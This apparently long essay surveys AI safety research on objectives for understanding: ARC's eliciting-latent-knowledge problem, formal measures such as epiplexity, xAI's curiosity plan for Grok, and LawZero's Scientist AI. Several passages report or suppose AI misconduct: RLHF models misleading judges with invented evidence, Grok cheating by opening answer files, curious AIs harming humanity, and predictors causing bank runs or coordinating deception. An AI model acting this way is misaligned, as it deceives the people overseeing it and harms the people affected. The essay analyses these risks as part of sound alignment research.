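An obvious approach is to train a second network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. People train it on cases where they are confident of the answer. Two very different reporters would do well in this training. ARC calls one the direct translator, which finds what the predictor knows about the diamond and puts it into words. The other is the human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe and says that. They agree whenever people get the answer right, and differ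 when people are fooled by a picture of the diamond in front of the camera.

Training may even favour the human simulator over the direct translator. If people label 10,000 cases and the thief has fooled them in 20, the direct translator agrees with 9,980 of the labels and the human simulator with all 10,000. More careful labelling would reduce the simulator's advantage, but even with no labelling mistakes, the two would only tie.

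*ELK Thought Dump* connects the problem to an old question about truth. We use a map's scale and key to relate it to the territory, and on the correspondence theory of truth, something similar relates beliefs to reality. The theory seems obvious, but its details are strange, and some philosophers have abandoned it for alternatives. A direct translator needs such a key to the predictor's internal state, and nobody has one. Seen this way, the problem is close to the one in *Decoding, not encoding*, which proposed using a machine to decode the human brain, except that here people have to decode the machine.

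ARC's researchers proposed many ways to favour the direct translator, then looked for a case where each would fail. For example, they considered penalizing complicated reporters, since translating might be simpler than simulating a person. But if the predictor's concepts are very unlike ours, translating could be more complicated. Penalizing computing time has a similar weakness. It helps if the predictor has already computed most of what the translator needs, but simulating a person could still be quicker than translating an enormous and unfamiliar model of the world.

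In early 2022 ARC also ran a contest for proposals. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in prizes, but none of them solved the problem in the worst case. ARC deliberately chose this very strict standard. A real predictor might use concepts much closer to ours, in which case a modest amount of training could be enough.

### Rewarding people's own understanding

A designer could avoid the question of what is inside the machine by rewarding it for what people come to understand. A machine rewarded only for describing its internal state accurately may give a completely correct description that no one can understand, whereas rewarding human understanding gives it an incentive to explain. But giving this reward requires checking whether people have understood, and the easiest way is to ask them. The machine is then rewarded whenever people think they have understood, even if they haven't.

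People are poor judges of how well they understand something. In experiments reported in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of familiar devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of them worked and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, because trying to explain the devices had shown them that they understood less than they had thought. Ratings fell much less for knowledge of procedures, such as how to bake biscuits, so the illusion seems especially strong for explanations, which are what the machine would be rewarded for providing.

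An explanation can produce this feeling without producing the understanding, and a machine that tried many explanations would learn which ones produce the feeling with the least effort. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found something similar in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people approve of. They used it to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to judge the answers within a few minutes.

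After the training, people approved more of the answers, but the answers were correct no more often. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on the passages and 18% on the programs. The model had learned to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and to write programs that passed the simple checks people tended to run. Nobody had rewarded it for misleading anyone. More time would probably have helped the judges, but people who rely on a machine because it knows more than they do will often lack both time and expertise.

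A better reward would test people on what they can do. Before and after the explanation, each person would predict the outcome of some new cases, and the machine would receive

reward = number correct afterwards − number correct before

A feeling of insight alone earns no reward this way. The tester has to keep the cases secret, or the machine will just supply the answers. The tester also has to choose the subject, since a machine that chose its own could teach people how switch boxes are wired and be rewarded for each new box. If the subject is good and the cases are new, it is hard to think of a way to score high without improving people's understanding.

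It works only when somebody can eventually find out the right answers. The owner of the vault could learn from the machine how to predict every video correctly and still not know whether the diamond was there.

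## Formal measures of learnable structure

A formula that measured structure directly in the data would not need an examiner who knows the right answers. Researchers have proposed several such formulas. These come closest to a formula for understanding, because they are meant to measure what an observer can learn from data, excluding the noise.

### Separating structure from noise

The formulas build on the two-part code, which describes data by giving a model and then the details the model doesn't specify. Suppose a string of 1,000 bits consists of 500 coin tosses, each written twice in a row. The model "any 1,000 bits" takes almost no space but leaves all 1,000 bits to write down. The rule that each toss appears twice takes perhaps 20 bits and leaves only 500, so the total falls to 520. Adding the result of the first toss to the model makes the model one bit longer and the remainder one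 bit shorter, so the total stays the same. The 20-bit rule therefore captures all the structure in the string, and the other 500 bits are noise.

In the 1980s Moshe Koppel introduced sophistication, which is roughly the size of the smallest model that gives a description of the data close to the shortest possible. The doubled tosses have a sophistication of about 20 bits. A string of ordinary coin tosses has almost no sophistication, although its Kolmogorov complexity is near the maximum.

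Charles Bennett's logical depth, from 1988, measures how long a nearly shortest program has to run before it prints the data. Coin tosses are shallow, because the program only has to copy them out. A string is deep if it has a short description but takes a long time to compute from that description.

Depth would make a poor objective because a machine could satisfy it with a string of no interest to anyone. The machine could start with a billion zeros, scramble them a trillion times with a fixed cipher and store the result. If there is no shortcut, every short program for that result has to repeat the whole calculation, so the string is very deep.

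Sophistication is harder to exploit, but it misses much of what we want to count. The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and its networks contain tens of millions of numbers. But the rules of chess and the learning method fit into a short program, and with unlimited time, a short program could play perfectly by searching every line of play. By this measure, AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues also point out that nobody can prove that any particular string has a sophistication above a certain limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, so a machine could never prove that it had scored above that limit.

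The obvious repair, comparing only descriptions that run within a time limit, makes the measure useless. Koppel required the model to finish on every input, which rules out a general-purpose interpreter. But an interpreter with a timer always finishes, so it can serve as the model for any string, with a short program for the string as the leftover part. The interpreter is the same size every time, so no string's sophistication can exceed that size.

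### Epiplexity

Epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, avoids this problem by using models that assign probabilities. Within a time limit T, an allowed program P must be able to calculate the probability of any given string and to generate random samples. A timed interpreter can't do this cheaply, because finding a string's probability would mean searching through the programs that might print it. Let X be the data, treated as random, and let |P| be the length of the program in bits. Then

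P* = the allowed program with the smallest |P| + average of log₂(1/P(X))

S_T(X) = |P*|

H_T(X) = average of log₂(1/P*(X))

S_T, the epiplexity, is the structure that an observer with time T can extract. H_T, the time-bounded entropy, is what still looks random to that observer.

Uniform noise has almost no epiplexity. For n coin tosses, a program of some small length c can assign equal probability to every string, so the smallest total S_T + H_T is at most n + c. No code for fair coin tosses can average fewer than n bits, so H_T is at least n. S_T is therefore at most c bits, regardless of n.

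Pseudorandom data gets nearly the same result. If no efficient test can distinguish the data from coin tosses with an advantage of more than ε, then S_T is at most c + nε for an observer with any reasonable time limit. For a good generator, ε is negligible.

The time limit also lets mathematics count as structured. *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, a blog post by kothasuhas, gives the example of all the theorems that the proof checker Lean accepts. A very short program can list them by trying every string, so they have little structure for an observer with unlimited time. An observer with limited time would probably do better with a longer program that stores patterns found in many proofs.

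Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler method adds up the gaps between the network's prediction error at each step and its final error. If the error falls steadily from 5 bits per symbol to 2 over a million symbols, the estimate is 1.5 million bits. On noise the error never falls, and on a simple pattern it falls almost at once, so both estimates are small. A more rigorous method trains a second network on data generated by the first and counts the bits needed to pass on what the first has learned. It usually takes two to ten times as long and gives a smaller figure, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

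### Experiments with automata, chess and text

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends only on itself and its two neighbours, so there are 256 rules. Finzi and colleagues gave networks a row of 64 cells and had them predict the row 48 steps later. Rule 15 produces a repeating pattern, which the networks learned quickly, so both S_T and H_T were low. The networks made no progress on Rule 30, which had the highest possible H_T and no measurable S_T. On Rule 54, the error kept falling slowly during training, giving a high S_T and a moderate H_T. The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, so the measure depends on something other than the length of the generating program.

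In another experiment, some networks were trained on chess games written as the moves followed by the final position. Others were trained with the position first, so they had to infer which moves could have led to it. Games in the second format were harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples, the position-first networks did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and considerably better at judging which side was ahead. This is good evidence that the extra structure was useful, though only for tasks close to the original one.

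Ordinary data turned out to be mostly noise by this measure. More than 99% of the information in a large set of small images was random, mainly the exact values of pixels. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games. For very large datasets, the paper derives an estimate from published measurements of how the error falls as training data grows:

S = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1 − β)

D is the number of tokens, while β and D₀ describe how quickly the error falls for that kind of data. With the paper's constants for text (β = 0.285 and D₀ = 1.49 billion), a trillion tokens contain about 90 billion bits of structure, or 11 gigabytes. This is roughly 3% of the total information and about 18 times the figure for a trillion tokens of images 32 pixels across.

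Epiplexity also rose in an earlier experiment whose method for choosing training text favoured text on which the network's error was falling fastest. The network trained on this text did better on a set of seven tests than one trained on an ordinary sample, although nobody had chosen the text for those tests. Finzi and colleagues treat this as evidence that epiplexity can help people choose data. They do not propose epiplexity as an agent's goal, and they say that high epiplexity does not guarantee better results on any particular task.

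### When a discovery lowers the score

Another experiment shows what could go wrong if an agent did have this goal. The networks had to predict the state of Rule 54 after 64 steps. Some predicted the final row directly, and others first wrote out intermediate rows. With little computing power, the direct method was better. Its epiplexity rose as computing power increased, probably because the networks were learning more of the shapes that move and collide in the patterns. Beyond a certain point, the step-by-step method suddenly became better and epiplexity fell abruptly, probably because the networks using it had found the simple rule itself.

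Most people would call finding the rule the real discovery, but a machine that maximised S_T would do better with patterns that took slightly more computing power to simulate than it had. It would then always have to learn a large collection of approximations. If it gained more computing power, it could let the automaton run for more steps before observing it. Finzi and colleagues regard the sudden drop as unusual, and they expect more computing power to reveal more structure in natural data. This is reassuring for people who choose data from the world, but a machine that can make its own data could still keep choosing patterns it can't simulate.

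A machine could also raise epiplexity (S_T) by setting itself puzzles. In one test, networks had to predict four steps of Rule 30 with up to five of the starting cells hidden. Hiding some cells increased the measured epiplexity because the networks had to learn to infer the missing cells as well as apply the rule.

Slow learning inflates the training-based estimates. In the example above, a network that took ten million symbols instead of one million to make the same improvement would score 15 million bits instead of 1.5 million. To avoid this, the researchers look for the training settings that give the shortest total description. An agent rewarded according to its own estimate would have a reason to look for worse settings, because learning more slowly would increase its reward.

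Repeated trivia, such as the telephone directory that philosophers use as an example of worthless knowledge, can also inflate the estimate. Suppose a device assigns random 30-bit telephone numbers to a million names and then queries each number a hundred times. The formal definition puts the numbers in H_T because they are random, like coin tosses. But a network that memorises them reduces its error from 30 bits per query to zero, so the estimate of S_T is at least 30 million bits.

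It would currently be hard to train a system directly on epiplexity. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither estimation method naturally gives a low-compute signal after each batch of training data. A machine could still use the estimates to decide what data to collect.

### Coherence progress

Schaul, Pape and colleagues (2011), in *Coherence Progress*, measure how well a new observation fits with earlier ones. Their measure uses a fixed compressor, so the score depends only on the data and not on how fast anything learns. If C is the compressed length, the similarity of two collections a and b is

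similarity(a, b) = C(a) + C(b) − C(a and b together)

The similarity of two parts of a history is the number of bits saved by compressing them together rather than separately. The coherence of a history is the average similarity over all the ways of dividing it in two, and coherence progress is the increase in coherence when a new observation arrives. A blank observation adds almost nothing to any compressed length, so it scores about zero. Noise adds its full length to every combined compressed length, so it also scores about zero. Familiar material scores little because the history is already coherent.

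The original compression-progress reward combines coherence progress with learning progress, which is the reduction in description length when the compressor itself improves. An ideal compressor can make coherence progress but no learning progress, because it already finds the shortest description and so cannot improve.

Schaul and colleagues tested the measure on Wikipedia articles about 50 animals. Starting with the article on humans, a program repeatedly added whichever article would increase coherence most. It added chimpanzee, hippopotamus, jaguar and leopard, and never added an empty or scrambled article. The order is plausible, but the researchers checked it only against their own sense of what a person would find interesting.

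They also calculated the reward when the same random string of n bits appears repeatedly. The reward is n/2 bits for the first repetition, n/4 for the next, and so on, so the total never exceeds n. The reward fades as it should, but it starts very high. A machine could record a billion coin tosses, play them back once for half a billion bits, and then do the same with a new billion. It would receive half a bit for every toss without learning anything from any of the recordings.

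### Predicting the next breakthrough

Coherence progress and the earlier rewards score an observation only after the machine has processed it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that a machine has to decide what is worth the effort before making that effort. They therefore define interestingness as expected future compression progress, which is how much further more effort is likely to shrink the combined description of a new object and everything the machine already has.

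They ask whether past progress can predict this. Imagine trying larger and larger models of some data. Let m be the size of the model that brought the last breakthrough, and t the size reached so far. The difference t − m is the stagnation length, and they prove that

chance of another breakthrough ≈ 2^−(t − m)

Each additional bit of stagnation halves the chance, so after 20 bits the chance is about one in a million. These figures are approximate, because the exponent has an error that can grow with the logarithm of the length of the data. For data a million bits long, this logarithm is about 20, so the formula is of little use unless stagnation is considerably longer than 20 bits.

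The result also depends on what kind of data the world is likely to produce. If the data were random bits, even a breakthrough would be expected to save only about 2 bits. If the data were the output of random programs, much more would remain to be found. When the best description so far is 100 bits longer than the largest model tried, a further breakthrough is about 99 times as likely with random programs as with random bits, and the expected saving is about 2,500 times as large. A third assumption, which also favours fast programs, makes further progress very unlikely, because a faster way to compress the data would already have turned up. An earlier version of the argument, Herrmann and Schmidhuber's *Position* (2026), describes the predictive value of past progress as highly sensitive to such assumptions.

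The theory measures effort on a scale that no physical machine could follow. To move from t-bit models to slightly larger ones, the machine may have to wait as long as the slowest program of that size takes to finish, and this time grows faster than any computable function. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore checked the trend by running every short program in three simple systems, each for up to 100,000 steps:

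| System | How it works | Programs run |
|---|---|---|
| 2-Tag | Repeatedly removes two symbols from the front of a word and adds others at the end | about 120 million |
| Rule 110 | An elementary cellular automaton, here with 512 cells in a ring | about 34 million |
| Brainfuck | A programming language with very few instructions | about 2.3 billion |

When several programs gave the same output, the researchers could see how the shortest description of that output shrank as they allowed more steps. In all three systems, the longer it had been since the last improvement, the less progress remained on average. The assumption that favours fast programs gave less pessimistic estimates than in theory, especially for Rule 110, where programs need some time to produce anything complicated.

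The agreement across three such different systems is good evidence for the general trend. But the longest Brainfuck programs had only 11 instructions, so the experiment is weak evidence about data as rich as laboratory records. The theory also implies that the size of the last breakthrough matters far less than how recent it was, whereas practical systems often rely mainly on size. For natural phenomena such as weather and living things, the researchers expect a long history of progress to be a better guide than the latest breakthrough alone.

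### Four inputs compared

The measures are easiest to compare on the same four inputs. The first is an endless row of zeros, and the second is fresh coin tosses. The third is a billion zeros encrypted with a 256-bit key that arrives after the encrypted data. The observer can run the cipher but cannot search for the key. The fourth is an endless supply of patterns from a cellular automaton, which are rich enough to study forever but which nobody needs. An asterisk marks a result that follows from the definitions but does not appear in the papers.

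| Measure | Zeros | Coin tosses | Encrypted zeros, then the key | Automaton patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophistication | near zero* | near zero* | at most a short program* | at most a short program* |
| Logical depth | low* | low* | low* | high, if there is no shortcut* |
| Epiplexity | near zero | near zero | near zero before the key; at most the cipher program after it* | high for Rule 54 |
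| Coherence progress | near zero | near zero | about half a billion bits* | positive, but fading for each kind of pattern* |
| Expected compression progress | near zero* | near zero | about a billion bits when the key arrives* | high |

Every measure gives the right result for zeros and coin tosses, as information gain did for the noisy television, but their results differ for the encrypted stream.

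Epiplexity handles this case well. Before the key arrives, the stream counts as noise. Afterwards, the best model is the decryption program, which adds thousands of bits to S_T, while the random key counts toward H_T. A second key adds 256 bits to H_T and nothing to S_T, because the same program handles both keys. If the observer already has the program, even the first key adds almost nothing to S_T. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) makes a similar point about market simulators, whose output can lose its epiplexity once the learner has the simulator's code.

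Coherence progress fails because the key makes the rest of the history compressible. Splitting the history in two leaves, on average, half of the encrypted stream in the part without the key, where it can't be compressed. Compressing the whole history together saves those half a billion bits, so coherence rises by that amount when the key arrives.

Expected compression progress does worse. For Herrmann and Schmidhuber, an object is most interesting when it lets the machine shorten its descriptions of what it already has, and the key does this for the stored stream. If a device releases keys on a regular schedule, the last breakthrough is also always recent, which is the sign of promise they recommend using.

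Sophistication and epiplexity are therefore the only measures that give low scores to both noise and the encrypted stream without rewarding long calculations for their own sake. Sophistication also gives the automaton a low score, but only because it assumes unlimited computing time, which lowers the score of chess strategy too. Epiplexity credits a learner for chess strategy and, for the same reason, for the automaton.

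With coherence progress, the reward for one kind of automaton pattern runs out. If any two batches of patterns share 1,000 bits of regularity that the compressor can use, the second batch earns 500 bits, the third 250, and the total never exceeds 1,000. But the machine can then switch to another rule. An automaton whose cells each respond to seven cells instead of three has 2¹²⁸ possible rules. Many produce only noise or simple repetition, but the machine would not run out of the others.

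Herrmann and Schmidhuber regard such worlds as promising rather than degenerate. They name the Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton, and the Mandelbrot set, a fractal, as artificial objects with almost endless layers of regularity. *Position* recommends building artificial environments like these so that systems can go on learning. Some evidence supports this. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that networks trained on complex automata did better on later tasks than networks trained on simple or chaotic ones. Training on such patterns may therefore be useful. But none of the formulas lowers the score once the training stops helping with anything else, so a machine that maximised such a score could study its own automata indefinitely and never look at the outside world.

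One remedy is to have a language model judge which patterns are worth learning, as the OMNI system does, on the grounds that such models have learned human ideas of what is worthwhile from human writing. Herrmann and Schmidhuber acknowledge that this works in practice, but object that what a person would want to learn next may not help a machine improve. Their objection makes sense if the aim is a machine that never stops learning, but producing science that people can use requires human judgment to rule out the automata, because every formula that detects the structure in chess also detects it in them.

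## AI systems meant to understand the world

Two organisations have made understanding the aim of an actual AI system without using any of these formulas. Elon Musk's company xAI wants its language model, Grok, to be curious about the universe. LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, is designing a system that would explain and predict the world but have no drive to learn more about it or to change it. For each project, we can ask whether the aim has trivial solutions and whether an AI that pursued it well would be good for people. The answers may differ, because an AI could do excellent science and still treat people badly.

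### Musk's argument

When Musk presented xAI in July 2023, he said he planned to build a good artificial general intelligence whose overarching purpose was to try to understand the universe (Fortune, 2023). He expected such an AI to favour humanity because a world with people is much more interesting than one without, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. Scott Alexander quotes this argument in the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Musk also liked the plan because it seemed to avoid the question of whose morality to program into an AI.

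In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned Musk about the plan at length in the interview *Elon Musk*. The argument Musk gave there needs four premises:

1. Developers can give an AI the goal of understanding the universe.
2. Understanding requires minds, so an AI with this goal would want intelligence to last, spread and take many forms.
3. Humanity is interesting, and getting rid of it would gain the AI very little.
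4. An AI that kept humanity for this reason would give it a good future.

Musk does not think people could control an AI vastly more intelligent than they are, so he thinks our future depends on what such an AI values. He offers the argument as a matter of probability and says that trying to give an AI this mission is better than not trying.

### Whether the goal has trivial solutions

Developers mostly shape an AI's goals by rewarding some behaviour and penalising other behaviour, but many different goals can produce the behaviour they reward. Alexander imagines training an AI to act curiously until it uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. The AI might have become curious in the ordinary sense, or it might have learned to maximise its knowledge of every atom in the solar system, with more weight on whatever interests people. Either goal would produce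 the same exploration. But an AI with the second goal might destroy the solar system once it was powerful enough, because it could be certain of every fact about an empty one.

Changing how knowledge is measured changes the trivial solution but doesn't remove it. Suppose an AI knows the positions of 900 out of 1,000 objects. If its goal is to maximize the share of facts it knows, it can destroy the other 100 objects and reach 100% without learning anything. If its goal is to maximize the number of facts it knows, destroying them doesn't help, but it can lay out a million identical blocks in a grid and know a million more positions.

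Alexander also describes an AI that is curious only about things that already exist. It might stop people from having children, since new people would complicate the world it was studying. An AI that measured interest by complexity might replace us with random noise. He suspects that under most formal definitions of curiosity, some boring thing would score far above anything we would find interesting. The noisy television, the encrypted stream and the cellular automata all support this suspicion.

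Musk's main safeguard against self-deception is to test ideas against physical reality. A badly designed rocket will blow up, and he expects to train future models with the same kind of test. This would weed out false theories, but none of Alexander's solutions needs a false theory. For example, an AI that had emptied the solar system would make perfectly accurate predictions about it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, likewise remarks that we would not want most of the ways to make the universe easier to understand.

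A more promising reply is that developers could select a concept the AI has already learned, here the everyday idea of curiosity. Nobody would call staring at noise or counting blocks curious, so selecting this concept makes the stranger examples less likely. But the AI's behaviour in training might not reveal whether it had learned this concept or one of Alexander's.

### Whether a curious AI would be good for people

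If xAI trains an AI that is curious in the way a great scientist is, the AI will have a reason to preserve itself and perhaps to build other AIs, because understanding requires minds. That alone doesn't give it a reason to preserve people, who Musk forecasts will eventually make up less than 1% of all intelligence. Musk answers that understanding benefits from variety, and that many copies of the same robot would add little. But Patel pointed out that the AI could make a million different kinds of robot.

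Musk argues more convincingly that eliminating humanity would free up only enough material for a tiny increase in the number of robots, and that the AI would never find out how humanity would have developed. Elsewhere in the interview, he says that Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's energy. This supports his argument, because an AI could leave us our sunlight, collect all the rest, and give up almost nothing.

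In absolute terms, however, that sunlight amounts to about 170,000 terawatts, some 340,000 times the average electricity use of the United States. An AI that cared only about understanding would leave it to us only if it learned more from watching humanity than it could from any other use of the same energy. Musk compares people with rocks, but as Patel and Mowshowitz both point out, he should compare them with the most interesting thing the AI could make instead. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* (If Anyone Builds It) that happy, healthy, free people are not a particularly efficient means of pursuing and producing truths, and conclude that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would kill us.

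The best reply is probably that extra energy may soon stop adding much to an AI's understanding. If understanding grew with the logarithm of energy, for example, taking our sunlight would add less than a billionth as much understanding as doubling the AI's energy. Even a slight interest in watching people could then outweigh that gain. But this would protect us only while we still had something to teach the AI and it couldn't learn the same thing using fewer resources.

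Even if a curious AI kept humans alive, their lives might not be good. Alexander notes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this usually turns out badly for the flies. Researchers have sometimes built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then moved on to other experiments once they found out. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also dissect a few thousand people to learn the general principles, then continue with simulations.

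Patel raised a similar worry by observing that people try to understand the universe without helping chimpanzees spread. Musk replied that people have set aside protected areas for chimpanzees, although they could have exterminated them. When Patel asked whether that was the best we could hope for, Musk said that Grok would care about expanding human civilisation and that he would tell it to. That instruction seems sensible, but Musk would not need to add it if wanting to understand the universe already led to wanting people to flourish.

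Alexander thinks understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it isn't the whole safety plan. For now, he would rather train AI to follow orders. Musk could then order the AI to be as curious as possible, and tell it to stop if it started dissecting people. If he made curiosity its basic goal, he could not take that back. This is a good argument for moving cautiously, although the safety of an obedient AI depends on who gives the orders.

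### What xAI has done with Grok

Musk told Patel that Grok should say what is correct, not what is politically correct. He wants it to reason from consistent axioms that are as close to the truth as possible, and to assign the right probability to its conclusions. He also wants debugging tools that trace a mistake or an attempted deception to the stage of training that caused it.

In 2025 xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Musk tried adjusting the instructions without success, then blamed problems in the underlying model. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please and too easy to manipulate. Grok sometimes answered as if it were Musk, and xAI eventually had to instruct it not to look up what Musk, xAI or Grok itself had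 said about controversial topics. Musk then proposed training new versions on data with the contaminating material removed.

Yudkowsky and Soares take the episode as evidence that nobody knows how to give an AI a precise desire. They are committed critics of the whole industry, but their reading seems fair, since xAI wanted a truthful chatbot and could not reliably get one through instructions. The episode is much weaker evidence about whether a truly curious AI would value people, because nothing suggests that Grok was truly curious.

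Patel doubted that making a model good at finding scientific truths would make it trustworthy in other ways. He pointed out that Soviet and Nazi physicists discovered new physics while working for those regimes. Musk answered that scientists who can't escape a system will do their physics within it. If anything, this supports Patel's point, because someone can then be rigorous about physics while serving almost any purpose.

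Patel also asked how xAI would stop a model from earning rewards dishonestly, for example by claiming to have designed a rocket engine correctly when no person could check the design. Musk replied that reality is the best verifier. But a test firing shows only whether the engine works. Patel said a model could respect the laws of physics and still mislead people about what it had done.

Grok 4.7 had the highest average cheating rate of the agents tested in the 2026 CheatBench results, which suggests that Patel was right to worry. The benchmark does not check whether an agent's statements are true, but an agent that opens an answer file when asked to work something out for itself is not seeking the truth in the way Musk describes. Mowshowitz says that what used to be xAI's safety team has left. Musk responded that safety teams have no real power and that safety is everyone's job at xAI.

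### Understanding without a drive to learn

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, founded LawZero in 2025 to develop what he calls Scientist AI. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes him describing "pure knowledge machines", which have no self and no goals of their own. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio describes a system without memory that takes some statements as given and returns the probability that another is true. Someone could ask it whether a drug will work, or whether another AI's proposed action is likely to cause harm.

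According to *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an agent has intelligence, goals and the means to act, each of which can vary in degree. LawZero wants to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. The paper compares the result to the laws of physics, which predict that an apple will fall but have no preference about where it lands.

Scientist AI differs from an agent that maximises understanding. Suppose two theories fit the past evidence equally well, but one gives a new drug a 90% chance of curing a patient and the other gives it a 10% chance. Treating the patient and observing the result would yield about 0.53 bits of information about which theory is right, so an agent that seeks information has a reason to get the patient to take the drug. Scientist AI would average the two predictions, answer "50%" and stop there. Fornasiere and colleagues say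 it has no drive to resolve uncertainty by intervening in the world.

This removes the main danger in Musk's plan. A system that gains nothing by learning more has no reason to take our sunlight or experiment on us. But people would have to choose and run the experiments themselves, because Scientist AI is supposed to understand what it can from existing evidence, not gather more.

### Learning what is true from what people say

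Most available training data is text, which people write for many reasons besides stating facts. LawZero proposes to rewrite the data so that it records who said what. For example, "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth" is a true record of a false claim. The system would train on the record and try to work out whether the claim is true.

Records of this kind can prevent the common mistake of counting copies of a claim as independent evidence. Suppose ten websites publish a claim, and each is four times as likely to publish it if it is true as if it is false. If the websites all checked independently, their agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4¹⁰, or about a million. If nine of them copied the tenth, it multiplies the odds only by 4. A system that has the sources and dates might detect the copying, which it could not do if given only ten identical sentences.

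Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design in mathematical form. The predictor Q tries to match a target:

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, data)

Here y is the statement being assessed and x is whatever the user takes as given. P is a broad set of initial probabilities, weighted toward simpler accounts of the world and updated on the data according to probability theory. No computer can calculate P exactly, so training can only bring Q closer to it. A second component, the explainer, suggests hypotheses that might bear on a question. The predictor estimates each hypothesis's probability and combines the results, so a user can inspect the reasoning behind an answer. The explainer doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the predictor checks everything it suggests.

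### Whether prediction has trivial solutions

This objective avoids the problem of the encrypted stream, though Bengio and colleagues do not discuss that case. Training scores the predictor by how far its answers are from the target, so a perfect score is zero. If the training data contained an encrypted stream without its key, the right answer to any question about the next bit would be 50%, and a predictor giving that answer would already score perfectly on those questions. Revealing the key would change the right answers, but that change would not improve the predictor's score. The predictor also cannot choose its data, so it could not arrange for such a stream to appear.

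A predictor that answered "50%" to every question would be useless, but it would satisfy the design's safety condition, which requires indifference to what happens as a result of a prediction. Bengio and colleagues note that this is true of constant predictors in general. The design also requires the predictor to match P, which rules out this trivial solution, much as the confidence term ruled out constant answers in Contrast-Consistent Search.

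A predictor that says what people would say is harder to rule out. Outside science and mathematics, nearly all of the data records claims, so the system rarely sees direct evidence about whether a claim is true. Its internal variable for "the drug works" might end up closer to "experts agree that the drug works". Bengio and colleagues expect the variable to represent the truth instead, because one fact can compactly explain many people's statements. They list this as an assumption that experiments still have to confirm, and acknowledge that the problem of eliciting latent knowledge is only partly solved. The experiments in which probes picked up a character's opinions instead of the truth are a reason for doubt, although those probes had no records of sources to learn from.

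Even a predictor that matched P exactly would still depend on people to ask questions worth answering.

### How a predictor could acquire goals

A predictor can influence the world through its answers. Suppose someone asks it how likely a bank is to fail and then publishes the answer. If the answer is 10%, depositors stay calm and the bank fails 10% of the time. If the answer is 99%, they withdraw their money and it fails 99% of the time. Both forecasts are accurate, but a system trained to predict the outcome as well as possible would learn to cause a bank run by announcing 99%, because the outcome then carries about 0.08 bits of surprise on average, compared with 0.47 bits for the 10% forecast.

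LawZero addresses this by keeping the consequences of predictions out of training, a property it calls consequence invariance. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data. It can learn to answer questions about what would happen if it gave a certain forecast, but training never favours a version of the predictor because of what its forecasts caused. When several forecasts would all come true, separate software chooses among them by rules that people can inspect. Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring accurate answers to these hypothetical questions is still an open problem.

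A dangerous predictor might also arise by accident. Bengio and colleagues consider a predictor that serves as its own guardrail, which withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated odds of some specified harm too far. To cause that harm, the predictor would have to underestimate the danger many times in a coordinated way. They prove that

chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

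Randomly initialised predictors can be grouped by how far they are from the target. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

The proof is short, so the argument depends on whether R and C are small, and nobody can calculate either directly. Bengio and colleagues illustrate R with a mental-health chatbot that could harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 messages to each. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

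They say that the theorem does not assume independence, but the illustration does, and errors in neural networks often have a common cause. If a single mistaken belief about manipulation caused all 10,000 errors, and one predictor in a hundred held it, the share would be 1%. Coordinated deception may well be as rare as they think, but a shared blind spot could be more common and do the same damage.

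The theorem also defines harm by P's predictions, not by real outcomes. If the data left out an important hazard, a predictor that matched P perfectly would miss it too. The guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, or cases in which several predictors interact.

### Misuse and agents built from predictors

People could still use an honest predictor to do a lot of harm. Someone could ask which steps would most probably produce a dangerous weapon, carry out the first one, report the result and ask again. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which set out the proposal in detail, warns that repeating this process would turn the predictor into an agent. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version refuse questions about what an agent would do, such as how an expert chemist would make a drug, and that another copy of the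 system screen out harmful requests.

Bengio does not think technical safeguards are enough. He told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons". In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said that a small group using AI to seize power was now probably a more likely catastrophe than an accidental loss of control, partly because he could see a way to prevent loss of control. He therefore wants countries to agree to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits, and not use it to dominate others.

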